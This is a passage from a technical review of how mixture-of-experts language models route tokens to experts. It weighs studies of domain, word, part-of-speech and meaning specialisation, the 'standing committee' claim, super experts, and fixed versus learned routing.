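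Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, tested whether experts specialise by subject in Mixtral 8x7B, a decoder with 32 layers that runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer. They measured how tokens from labelled subsets of the Pile, a large text collection, spread over the experts in the first, a middle and the last layer. The spread was very similar for ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics had a slightly different spread, mainly in the first and last layers, which Jiang and colleagues think is because the dataset is synthetic and covers little of natural language. They did find patterns at the level of words when they coloured passages of text by expert. The tokens that make up "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and indentation in code always went to the same experts.

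They also counted how often two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert. Random routing would give 12.5%. Depending on the subset, the rate was 13.6% to 14.9% in the first layer, 23.6% to 28.4% in the middle layer and 19.7% to 26.3% in the last. Uneven use of the experts could also cause repeats, but to reach 28%, one expert would have to be the first choice for about half of all tokens, with the other seven sharing the rest equally. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) found that Mixtral's router uses most experts fairly evenly, and that runs of more than four tokens on one expert are common. Neighbouring tokens therefore probably share something that influences the router in the middle layers, perhaps a word, phrase or subject. An average over a whole subset of the Pile can hide such local patterns.

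Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, compared several ways of sorting the text in a single model. OpenMoE-8B has 32 experts in each MoE layer and selects 2 for each token, alongside a feed-forward network that runs on every token. Xue and colleagues plotted the share of tokens that each expert received in the third MoE layer:

- **Sources.** The subsets of RedPajama, a training dataset, spread almost evenly. One expert received slightly more code and another slightly more text from books.
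- **Programming languages.** Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python showed no significant specialisation.
- **Natural languages.** Translations of the same talks into 12 languages separated fairly clearly. Simplified and traditional Chinese went largely to the same two experts, and Japanese and Korean shared another.
- **Tokens.** Each of the tokens they plotted, such as "ed" and "an", went mostly to a few experts, although "ed" can end many different words.

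The tokens each expert received most often also formed recognisable groups. One expert received "have", "has" and "had", while another received "can", "will" and "would". Xue and colleagues concluded that routing depends on the token's identity and that context has little effect. Their plots are better evidence for the claim about identity than for the claim about context. If a token goes mostly to a few experts, context may still determine which of them receives it.

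The assignments also formed early. Xue and colleagues compared versions of the model saved at different points in training and found almost the same routing for "ed" and "an" in each, even though they had changed the training objective and greatly reduced the share of code in the training data in between. They suggest that the division perpetuates itself, because sending a token to an expert that has never processed it would raise the error, and training would then push the token back to its usual expert.

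### OLMoE and Mixtral compared

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, applied one measure to both their own model and Mixtral. For expert $i$ and domain $D$, it is

$$\text{domain share}(i,D)=\frac{\text{tokens of } D \text{ for which } i \text{ is among the top } k}{\text{all tokens of } D}.$$

If routing were even, each expert would receive 12.5% of a domain's tokens in OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts for each token, and 25% in Mixtral. A share of 100% means that the expert receives every token of the domain, but it may also receive tokens from other domains.

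In OLMoE, many experts received far more or far less than 12.5% of the tokens from distinctive domains such as arXiv and GitHub, where 12.5% is the share each expert would receive under even routing. One expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of arXiv tokens. The shares were much more even for C4, a general collection of web pages. In Mixtral, where the even share is 25%, experts stayed close to it in every plotted domain and layer.

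The even shares for web text are partly a result of load balancing, because web pages made up about 95% of OLMoE's training tokens. If load balancing worked perfectly, every expert would receive 12.5% of all tokens. An expert's share of the web tokens would then have to fall between 7.9%, if it received every token from the other sources, and 13.2%, if it received none of them, however specialised it was within web text. ArXiv made up only about 0.5% of the training tokens, so an expert could receive any share of them. Requiring equal use of the experts within every sequence would prevent this variation.

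Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesise that Mixtral's developers made its experts by copying the feed-forward layers of a finished dense model, Mistral 7B, a method known as upcycling. Experts that start out identical may stay similar. Xue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-MoE, which was trained from scratch, routed tokens by identity much as OpenMoE did, while Mixtral did not. They then made the same guess about Mixtral, citing a social media post.

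This remains a conjecture, and the number of experts is another possible explanation. If OLMoE's 64 experts were merged at random into 8 large ones, some of their preferences would cancel. If the preferences were independent, the typical deviation from an even share would shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt8$, or 2.8, relative to that share. Mixtral could look less specialised for this reason even if it had been trained from scratch. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that earlier models with 8 to 32 experts may have had too few for fine-grained specialisation. A fair test would compare two models with the same experts and data, one upcycled and one trained from scratch.

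### How words create domain preferences

For single words, Muennighoff and colleagues used the same measure with a kind of token in place of a domain. They took a random 0.5% of the C4 validation data, considered only the expert with the highest score for each token, and ignored tokens with fewer than ten occurrences. An even share is then 1/64, or 1.6%. The shares in layer 7 were often far higher:

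| Expert in layer 7 | Examples of input tokens and the share of their occurrences it received |
|---|---|
| 43 | "Armenian" 100%, "Iraq" 95%, "Lebanon" 90%, "Egypt" 86% |
| 7 | "Jesus" 98%, "Quran" 80%, "Spirit" 66%, "Christ" 65% |
| 3 | "brother" 91%, "daughter" 78%, "father" 72%, "wife" 70% |
| 4 | "sq" 89%, "YR" 63%, "PCR" 46%, "median" 41% |
| 23 | "Therefore" 55%, "So" 46%, "And" 44%, "But" 38% |

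These are selected examples, not averages over all experts and tokens. Experts 43 and 7 received words from recognisable subjects, while expert 23 received words that can open a sentence on any subject, so it would look like a generalist in a count by domain.

Word preferences can also explain domain preferences. Expert 3 was among the experts in layer 7 that received the most tokens from books, where family words are common. Expert 4, which tends to receive units and measurements, received many tokens from arXiv and GitHub but not from books. Xue and colleagues found a similar case in OpenMoE, where much of the code and mathematics went to an expert that mostly received "=", "and" and line breaks.

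To see how far this explanation can go, suppose the router ignores context entirely and sends a fixed fraction $r_i(x)$ of the occurrences of token $x$ to expert $i$. The expert's share of domain $D$ is then

$$\text{domain share}(i,D)=\sum_x p(x\mid D)\,r_i(x),$$

where $p(x\mid D)$ is the frequency of the token in the domain. Take an expert that receives all punctuation and line breaks and nothing else. If these make up 12% of biology abstracts, 11% of philosophy papers and 30% of code, the expert's shares are 12%, 11% and 30%. Where 12.5% is an even share, it would pass for a specialist in code and a generalist in the other two, although its rule is the same everywhere.

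The formula also limits what words alone can explain. The difference between an expert's shares of two domains can't exceed

$$\tfrac12\sum_x\bigl|p(x\mid D_1)-p(x\mid D_2)\bigr|,$$

which is the fraction of tokens one would have to replace to give one domain the word frequencies of the other. A larger difference would prove that the router uses context. A smaller one proves nothing either way, so a more direct test is to count only words that all the domains share.

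### The Pile again, in a newer model

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile through the model and recorded the routing in layers 4, 12 and 20. For each expert $i$ and subset $u$, they calculated the subset's share of the expert's tokens, divided by its share of all tokens. This ratio is closely related to the measure in OLMoE, because by Bayes' rule

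$$\frac{p(u\mid i)}{p(u)}=\frac{p(i\mid u)}{p(i)}.$$

The right-hand side is the expert's domain share divided by its share of all tokens. The division keeps an expert from looking specialised just because it receives many tokens in every domain. A value of 1 means that the expert receives tokens from the domain at the same rate as tokens overall. For an expert with an average load, the highest possible value is 8 in OLMoE and 4 in Mixtral.

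Most ratios in gpt-oss-20b were close to 1 in all three layers, though a few experts had high values for particular subsets, such as GitHub or ArXiv. If each subset had its own experts, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence that the experts don't specialise by Pile subset. They add that the experts' true domains might cut across the subsets or follow syntax instead of topic.

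The contrast with OLMoE may be smaller than it seems. Muennighoff and colleagues focused on the experts with extreme shares, whereas Lasy and colleagues focused on what most experts receive. A layer can have a few experts that receive most of arXiv and many others that receive an average share of every domain. But what most experts receive matters more for claim 2 of the classic view, that the router gives each region its own experts, because a few specialised experts aren't enough to support that claim if regions are subjects.

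Lasy and colleagues also tested how well token identity predicts routing. They recorded which experts each kind of token usually went to, used this record to predict the experts for new occurrences, and scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. A perfect prediction scores 1, and random guesses that selected experts as often as the router does would score about 0.125 in OLMoE. Token identity scored 0.564 in layer 11 of OLMoE and 0.296 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Adding the previous token raised these scores to 0.633 and 0.356. Predictions from features of the hidden state reached 0.740 and 0.730.

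The account of routing in *OpenMoE* doesn't hold for every newer model. Token identity predicts much of the routing in OLMoE, but far less in the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, where the hidden state contains a lot of relevant information that the token and its predecessor do not. In gpt-oss-20b, the score for token identity was 0.472 in layer 4, 0.296 in layer 12 and 0.369 in layer 20.

### Changes from layer to layer

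A small translation model shows the change with depth most clearly. *Same-Expert Iteration Improves a Translation MoE Where Expert Communication Does Not* examines a four-layer decoder with about 290 million parameters, trained on 4.3 million English-German sentence pairs. Each layer has 32 experts and runs 2 on each token. The study collected the tokens each expert received from about 201,000 validation sequences and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, normalised to 0–1, between every pair of experts in a layer. The last column gives the largest share of a word's routing that went to any one expert, averaged over words weighted by frequency.

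| Layer | Mean divergence | Lowest pair | Highest pair | Largest share of a word's routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The token groups in layer 0 resembled grammatical categories. One expert's most frequent tokens were German articles and pronouns, and others received mainly German prepositions, German verb forms or English function words. By layer 3, many experts had the same most frequent tokens, such as commas, full stops and articles, and differed mainly in their rarer ones.

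Individual pairs of experts varied widely around these averages. Even in layer 0, at least one pair had almost identical token distributions, and in layer 3 at least one pair had almost nothing in common. The model also used its experts very unevenly. The standard deviation of their loads was between 1.4 and 1.9 times the mean, depending on the layer. Experts with few tokens tend to have high divergences, so rarely used experts may account for part of the average. Uneven use can't easily explain why the average fell with depth, because the loads were less even in layer 3 than in layer 0. All these figures come from one training run.

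OLMoE shows the opposite trend, with individual words more strongly tied to particular experts in later layers. Different measures alone don't explain this, since the last column of the table is close to what Muennighoff and colleagues calculated, and it falls with depth. But the models are very different: the translation model has 4 layers, while OLMoE has 16 and works on general text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read. If the same is true of the translation model, counting input tokens would make its last layer look more mixed than it is. Counting predicted tokens could settle this.

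Results on languages are equally mixed, and again vocabulary may be part of the reason. OpenMoE's tokenizer usually gives different languages different tokens, so experts that specialise by token will also specialise by language. The translation study trained another version of its model, with one active expert, on English-German and English-French pairs together, and the experts received tokens from both pairs about equally often. The two pairs shared a set of word pieces and both contained English, so they were not very distinct domains.

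In the same experiment, the mean expert purity was 0.13. The study defines purity as the larger of the two language pairs' shares of an expert's tokens, so it is at least 0.5 for any expert in use, but unused experts count as zero. At most about a quarter of the experts can therefore have been in use, and the mean is low more because of unused experts than because experts received a mix of both language pairs.

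*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues) compared the routing of parallel texts in several languages. Routing was language-specific in early and late layers but much more similar across languages in the middle layers. A study of a single layer could therefore find either pattern, depending on the layer.

### Parts of speech

Antoine and colleagues tested whether routing follows grammar. They ran 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens, through six models and labelled each token with its word's part of speech. In each layer, they measured the combined share of each part of speech that went to the $k$ experts receiving the most of it, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs on each token. They also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each expert's mix of parts of speech and that of the whole text. The divergence is zero if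 the two mixes are the same. Finally, they trained a small classifier to predict a token's part of speech from the list of experts that processed it throughout the model.

| Model | Active experts | Share of the top $k$ experts | Even share | Mean divergence | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.23 | 0.84 |
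| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.53 | 0.75 |

All the shares are well above an even split, and some categories have even higher shares. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts received 84.5% of the punctuation. An even split is an imperfect baseline, though, because an expert that receives many tokens of every kind ranks near the top for every part of speech. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* found such experts in DeepSeek, where one expert in some layers processes most tokens. The divergence avoids this problem because it depends on the mix of tokens each expert receives, not the number.

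The divergence of an expert that receives a fraction $s$ of all tokens can't exceed $\log(1/s)$, because no category can be more than $1/s$ times as common among its tokens as in the whole text. With natural logarithms, the limit for an expert with an average load is 1.39 in Mixtral and 2.71 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Dividing each model's divergence by its limit reduces the gap between them from a factor of 3.2 to 1.6. So the number of experts accounts for part of Mixtral's low divergence, but probably not all of it.

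The same numbers are relevant to the upcycling conjecture. Muennighoff and colleagues mention that the developers of Qwen2-MoE also started from a dense model, though they added random noise to the copies. If they built the earlier Qwen1.5-MoE, which has the highest divergence in the table, in a similar way, then starting from a dense model does not by itself prevent specialisation.

Antoine and colleagues interpret the classifier's accuracy as a sign that routers capture syntactic information. But choosing the most common part of speech for each word was right 91% of the time, more often than any of the classifiers. A router that responded only to word identity could therefore produce these results without representing grammar. The lower accuracy for OLMoE may also be partly due to the format of the data. The classifier appears to have received the experts' numbers as quantities, as if expert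 12 were more similar to expert 13 than to expert 50. This is a bigger problem when there are many experts.

In three of the six models, discarding the early layers reduced accuracy more than discarding the late ones. This agrees with the translation model, whose early layers separated words most sharply. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* found similarly partial preferences. Its test sentences on grammar went more often to experts 1 and 3, and those on syntax to experts 3 to 5. Expert 3 appears in both groups, and every category spread over several experts.

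### Word meaning

Olson and colleagues asked whether routing changes with the meaning of a word when its spelling stays the same. They tested six models, from Mixtral 8x7B to DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts in a layer and selects 8. In the first experiment, 1,000 pairs of sentences contained the same word in either the same or different senses. One can carry camping gear, for instance, and sound can carry over water. The prompt asked for a definition of the word in its context and ended by repeating the word. Olson and colleagues then counted how many experts, $o$, the routing for the two sentences had in common. They corrected for chance with the score

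$$\frac{o-k^2/E}{k-k^2/E},$$

where $k^2/E$ is the expected overlap of two random selections. For DeepSeek-R1 the expected overlap is 0.25 experts, so 5 shared experts would give a score of 0.61.

The overlap was higher in all six models when the sense was the same, and the differences were statistically significant ($p<0.001$). They were largest in the middle layers and tended to grow with the size of the model. However, meaning affected only a small part of the selection. The differences were a few hundredths on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and in DeepSeek-R1 even a difference of 0.06 would be less than half an expert out of eight.

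The first experiment also doesn't separate a word's meaning from the topic of the sentence. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense are more likely to be about similar things, so the router may be responding to the topic. The second experiment avoids this problem by replacing one word and keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. In "My last show was glorious!", replacing "glorious" with "splendid" preserves the meaning, while "notable" changes it. In all six models, replacements that preserved the meaning shared more experts with the original word than those that changed it ($p<0.0001$). But words with similar meanings may have similar vectors before the model has processed any context, so only the first experiment shows that context changes the routing of a given word.

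## The claim that a few experts serve every subject

Wang and colleagues go further than the studies that found mixed experts, arguing that each layer has a "standing committee", a small group of experts that receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject, while the other experts supply specialist knowledge. If they are right, claim 2 of the classic view is wrong about subjects, because the router sends mathematics and law to much the same experts.

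They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They grouped the subjects into nine domains: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, computing and engineering, social sciences, humanities, language, and business and law. In each layer, they averaged the router's weights over a domain's questions and took the $k$ experts with the highest averages as that domain's set.

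These sets were nearly the same across domains, with a mean Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, this means that two domains typically share seven or all eight of their experts, whereas sets chosen at random would have a similarity of only about 0.07. Even the lowest value in the study, 0.53 in Qwen3, corresponds to five or six shared experts out of eight.

### Choosing the committee

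The committee is a smaller group than the $k$ experts in these sets. Wang and colleagues select it in four steps:

1. They record the router's weights for all experts on each question, at the last token of the prompt unless they state otherwise.
2. They check how clearly each domain's routing separates from that of the other domains, and keep only domains that separate well.
3. They rank the experts within each domain. Candidates must be in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains, which with nine domains means at least eight.
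4. They calculate the mean and variance of each candidate's rank. A candidate joins the committee unless another one is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

Step 2 is compatible with the conclusion, even though it admits only domains with distinctive routing. It compares weights, which the Jaccard similarity ignores, so two domains could both be admitted while using the same eight experts in consistently different proportions.

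The table shows the layers that Wang and colleagues chose as examples. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the share a committee would have if the router always used the same $k$ experts and weighted them equally.

| Model | Layer | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Share with $k$ equal experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 2 | 3 | 43.9% | 37.5% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
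| OLMoE | 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 4 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

The highest share, 70.5%, is close to the 66.7% that four of the six experts that run on a token would have under equal weights. The committee is unusual because the same experts keep running, not because they carry so much weight when they do. In the full results, it takes more than half the weight in only 10 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 expert layers, 5 of Qwen3's 48 and none of OLMoE's 16.

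Wang and colleagues also treat the small size of the committees as a sign of centralisation, and note that it stays similar when a layer has 128 experts instead of 64. But the selection rule largely guarantees small committees. Nine domains with eight places each give 72 places, so at most nine experts can appear in eight or more domains, however many experts the layer has. Step 4 then removes some of these. An expert that ranks second in every domain drops out if another ranks first in every domain, although both are equally constant. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, experts 1 and 9 are in the top six for all nine domains, yet neither is on the committee.

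Committee membership also depends strongly on $k$, the number of active experts. When Wang and colleagues ran OLMoE with six active experts instead of eight, 39% of the original members remained on the committee. The share was 17% with four active experts and below 30% with 12 or 16.

### What the Gini coefficient adds

As further evidence of concentration, Wang and colleagues report the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. If $c_i$ is the average routing weight of expert $i$ over all domains, it is

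$$G=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}|c_i-c_j|}{2E\sum_{i=1}^{E}c_i}.$$

The measure is 0 when all experts have equal weight and close to 1 when one expert has all the weight. The reported values of about 0.9 are high on this scale, but values for a model that runs few experts at a time should be compared with a baseline other than 0.

Suppose the router always uses the same $k$ experts and gives each a weight of $1/k$. The double sum then has $2k(E-k)$ terms that pair a used expert with an unused one. Each of these terms is $1/k$ and all others are zero, so

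$$G=\frac{2k(E-k)\cdot\frac1k}{2E}=1-\frac kE.$$

This baseline follows from the definition but does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Mean Jaccard similarity | Reported Gini coefficient | $1-k/E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.874 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.867 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The reported values exceed the baseline by only 0.01 to 0.02. This confirms that the domains use nearly the same $k$ experts, as the Jaccard similarity already showed, and indicates that these experts share the weight slightly unequally. Qwen3 has the highest baseline of the three models, because 8 is a smaller fraction of 128 than of 64, and its value exceeds the baseline by the least. Its high value is therefore weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' inference that a larger pool of experts increases the dominance of a few.

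### The last token of an exam question

A more serious problem is that the paper measured routing at the last token of the prompt. MMLU prompts usually list four options and end with "Answer:". The paper does not print its prompts, but if they have this form, the last token is the same for every subject and the model is about to predict one of the same four letters. In OLMoE, token identity alone predicts much of the routing, and routing in the later layers depends heavily on the token the model is about to predict. The router could therefore send "plaintiff" and "benzene" to entirely different experts, and measurements at the last token would still show almost complete overlap between the experts used for law and chemistry.

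Two other findings support the same conclusion. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that in OLMoE, the overlap between the neurons selected for different domains rises from 23.68% to 48.24% when the comparison includes only tokens that all domains share. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) describes pairs of queries that use almost the same experts throughout the prompt but sometimes very different ones once the model starts to answer.

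Routing over all tokens is much less concentrated. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing of at least 100,000 tokens each of English and Hebrew in the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, excluding special tokens such as those of the chat template. They measured the entropy of expert use, which is 7 bits if all 128 experts are used equally and 3 bits if the same eight are used for every token. In most layers it was between 5.0 and 5.5 bits, equivalent to using 32 to 45 experts equally. This rules out a fixed set of eight, but not a smaller core. If three experts ran on every token and the other five were drawn evenly from the remaining 125, the entropy would still be 5.9 bits.

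The load on the busiest expert is a better test of whether such a core exists. An expert that ran on every token in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have 16 times the average load. *TopoEP* (2026) found that the busiest expert in a layer had, on average, 7.3 times the average load on mathematical text and 7.1 times on code, which means it ran on a little under half the tokens. Even three experts this busy would fill only 17% of the places in a layer, whereas the committees of three that Wang and colleagues found in the same model have 39% to 51% of the routing weight. Places and weights are different quantities, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the last token of an exam question is not typical. Some experts are still very busy within a single domain, so a weaker claim may be true, that there are a few popular experts but no permanent core.

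In a case study, Wang and colleagues found that question marks and words such as "the", "in" and "which" repeatedly activated the same committee members in at least three domains. Technical terms had no such stable experts. Wang and colleagues infer that the committee controls reasoning and grammar, but a router that sends each common word to its usual experts, whatever the subject, would produce the same pattern.

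### Committees on web text

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web pages to check whether the exam format had produced the committee. They took 100 texts in each of ten languages, cut each text off at 512 tokens and sorted the languages into four groups. Committees of one to four experts appeared again in the 14 layers they report and received 12% to 66% of the routing weight. This is their best reply to the objection about the last token, because web pages don't share a fixed ending, although many end with a full stop.

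However, the committees for web text and MMLU had mostly different members. They shared one expert in eight of the 14 layers and none in the other six, so 8 of the 28 members on web text were also members on MMLU. That is more than the roughly one expected by chance, but a core that served every subject should consist of much the same experts in both datasets.

The change of language does not fully explain this difference. With four groups, the 80% rule requires an expert to be in the top six for all of them, including the group that combines English and Russian. Part of the difference may come from step 4, which can select different experts from similar sets. The rest suggests that the committee depends on the type of text, or on the type of token at which it is measured.

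### Removing the committee

Wang and colleagues tested whether the committee matters by suppressing its members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and rescaling the remaining weights. The unchanged model answered 39% of MMLU questions correctly and gave no answer to 3%. Suppressing the committee in one of the first three layers reduced correct answers to 12–19%, and suppressing it in a middle or deep layer reduced them to 3–11%. Depending on the layer, the model gave no answer to 33–38% of questions.

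The model clearly depended on these experts, but its errors don't look like a loss of knowledge or reasoning. Random guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time. Without the committee in layer 26, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct. Such a low rate suggests that many outputs counted as wrong were not valid choices, or that the model had a systematic fault in producing the answer letter. Either might be expected if the committee consists of the experts that run just before the model answers.

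Wang and colleagues also report no control that removes other experts. In layer 19, the committee makes up four of the six routed experts that typically run at the last token. Four experts chosen at random from the 64 would include, on average, fewer than one of those six, so removing them would be a much milder intervention. A fairer control would remove experts outside the committee that run as often, such as experts 1 and 9 in layer 3. The paper's list of limitations still describes the study as observational and leaves targeted ablations to future work.

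Routing weight is a poor guide to an expert's importance. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed single experts at individual tokens in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and measured the change in the next-token error. They compared the active experts that ranked highest and lowest on four statistics, including how often an expert runs and its average weight when it does. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more harm in any of the 15 layers tested.

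Engmann and colleagues also found that OLMoE tolerates much larger removals. They tested six layers by removing up to seven of a token's eight active experts. In five of these, all in the first ten layers, this raised the error by no more than 0.083 nats on average, which is about a 9% increase in perplexity. In the last layer the increase was 0.431 nats, though a minority of tokens accounted for most of it. These figures are for one token at a time in ordinary text, so they do not contradict the collapse on MMLU, but they make it more surprising, particularly in layers 10 and 21 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the committee is a single expert.

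### Super experts

A few experts can be indispensable to every subject without doing any of the reasoning. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies these "super experts" by the extreme size of certain values in their outputs. The definition does not depend on how many tokens an expert receives, although Wang and colleagues describe super experts as unusually active. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two. The same experts were identified on general text, mathematics and code, and they remained super experts after further training of the finished base model.

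The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token of a text, and their outputs add enormous values to that token's hidden state. Many attention heads in later layers then direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Such a token is called an attention sink, and models rely on it to keep the rest of their attention properly distributed. When Su and colleagues removed the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, attention to the first token fell by around 90%. The model's score in reasoning mode on a set of 500 mathematics problems dropped from 88% to 1.4%, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

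The same study includes the kind of control that the committee test lacks. Removing the two super experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered its MMLU accuracy from 55.0% to 41.8%, while removing two random experts left it at 55.1%. Removing arbitrary experts is therefore unlikely to wreck the model, although random experts are usually used much less than committee members.

Neither of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's super experts was on a committee that Wang and colleagues suppressed, so this mechanism does not directly explain their result. It does, however, undermine the practice of inferring an expert's function from the damage caused by removing it. Removing a super expert ruins mathematical reasoning because it disrupts attention throughout the text. Suppressing a committee member might likewise ruin exam results by disrupting how the model produces an answer.

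### The supposed conflict with load balancing

Wang and colleagues suggest that load balancing may hold models back by countering their natural tendency to centralise. In a balanced layer of OLMoE, any three experts would fill 4.7% of the places, while the committee of three in its last layer has 44% of the routing weight. Both figures can hold because load balancing applies to all the tokens in the training data. If a question has 100 tokens, the last one accounts for only 1% of the routing, so the same eight experts could process the last token of every question and still have an average load overall.

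Showing a conflict requires changing the strength of the balancing penalty and observing the effect on training. Bar Joseph and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind when they continued training existing models on Hebrew and English. A penalty coefficient of 0.02 made the error jump early in training and recover slowly, while 0.002 gave a steady decline to a lower final error. Using no penalty also did harm, as the routing then adapted much less to the new text.

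## Experiments that change how tokens are assigned to experts

To learn why the router divides text as it does, or whether the model would do worse with a different division, researchers have to change the assignment and compare the resulting models, because counts of what each expert receives cannot answer either question. The simplest change is to remove the router.

### Fixed rules instead of a router

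In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) replaced the router with a lookup table fixed before training. The table assigned each distinct token to one expert, so "the" went to the same expert in every context. They trained on Reddit discussions, with 64 experts in one layer and one expert active per token, and compared several such tables with a learned router. The dense model in the first row has no experts but needs about the same computation per token.

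| How the layer selects an expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router with load balancing | 23.65 |
| Learned router without load balancing | 24.80 |
| Table filled at random | 23.22 |
| Table balanced by token frequency | 23.16 |
| Table that gives similar tokens the same expert | 23.90 |
| Table that spreads similar tokens over the experts | 23.17 |
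| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The random table did better than the learned router, although each of its experts processed about 125 unrelated kinds of token. Assigning similar tokens to the same expert is closest to the classic view, but it worked worse than assigning them to different experts. Roller and colleagues suggest that experts help most with fine distinctions. Similar tokens are the hardest to tell apart, so it may help if different experts process them.

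This weakens claim 4, that a model performs well because each expert fits one coherent region. But it doesn't support the rival explanation, that extra parameters alone improve performance, because selecting experts by position uses just as many parameters and brought no improvement over the dense model. An expert seems to help when it always receives the same kinds of input, even if those kinds have nothing in common. A defender of the classic view could reply that each kind of token is a small region, and that a random table gives each expert 125 of them.

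Fixed tables did not always beat learned routers. With 16 experts in each of five layers, the best learned router scored 23.00, better than the table's 23.21. The table also did worse than a learned router on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of about 268,000 entries. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) describes a built-in problem with balance: a table can't split a very common token between experts, so the loads become less even as the number of experts grows. With 64 experts, any token that makes up more than 1.6% of the text overfills its expert.

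Olson and colleagues list Roller's study among several in which random routing performed about as well as top-k routing. However, Roller's table was random only in how it was filled, and it never changed afterwards. *Self-Routing* (2026) found that random routing performed substantially worse than a learned router, but that scores from a fixed random projection of the hidden state were competitive. Even with a fixed projection, a token can move to a different expert during training, because the layers below still train and can change its hidden state.

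*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a perplexity of 33.93 for its best learned router, 35.03 for a frozen random router and 36.04 for assignment by position. The last two figures each come from a single run. These gaps, which the paper treats as modest, may be a large part of what the experts contribute. Assignment by position raised perplexity by 6%, and in Roller's experiment the dense model was only 5% worse than the model with a learned router.

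*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that still uses a fixed table to assign tokens by identity in its first few layers, with a learned router in the rest. This fits the *RouterInterp* results for gpt-oss-20b, where token identity predicted routing best in an early layer. However, *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) reports lower scores when a fixed, evenly balanced assignment replaced learned routing during further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, and attributes this to experts having become too alike. Those experts had developed under a different assignment, so the change itself may also have lowered the scores.

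### How load balancing can rule out domain experts

Most developers keep the learned router and influence it through load balancing. The usual penalty, the load-balancing loss, is

$$L=E\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_iP_i,$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all selections and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it, both over some set of tokens. The share $f_i$ is a count and has no gradient, so training lowers the loss through $P_i$. The push is strongest for the experts with the largest shares. If the shares equal the probabilities, the loss has its minimum of 1 when every expert has a share of $1/E$.

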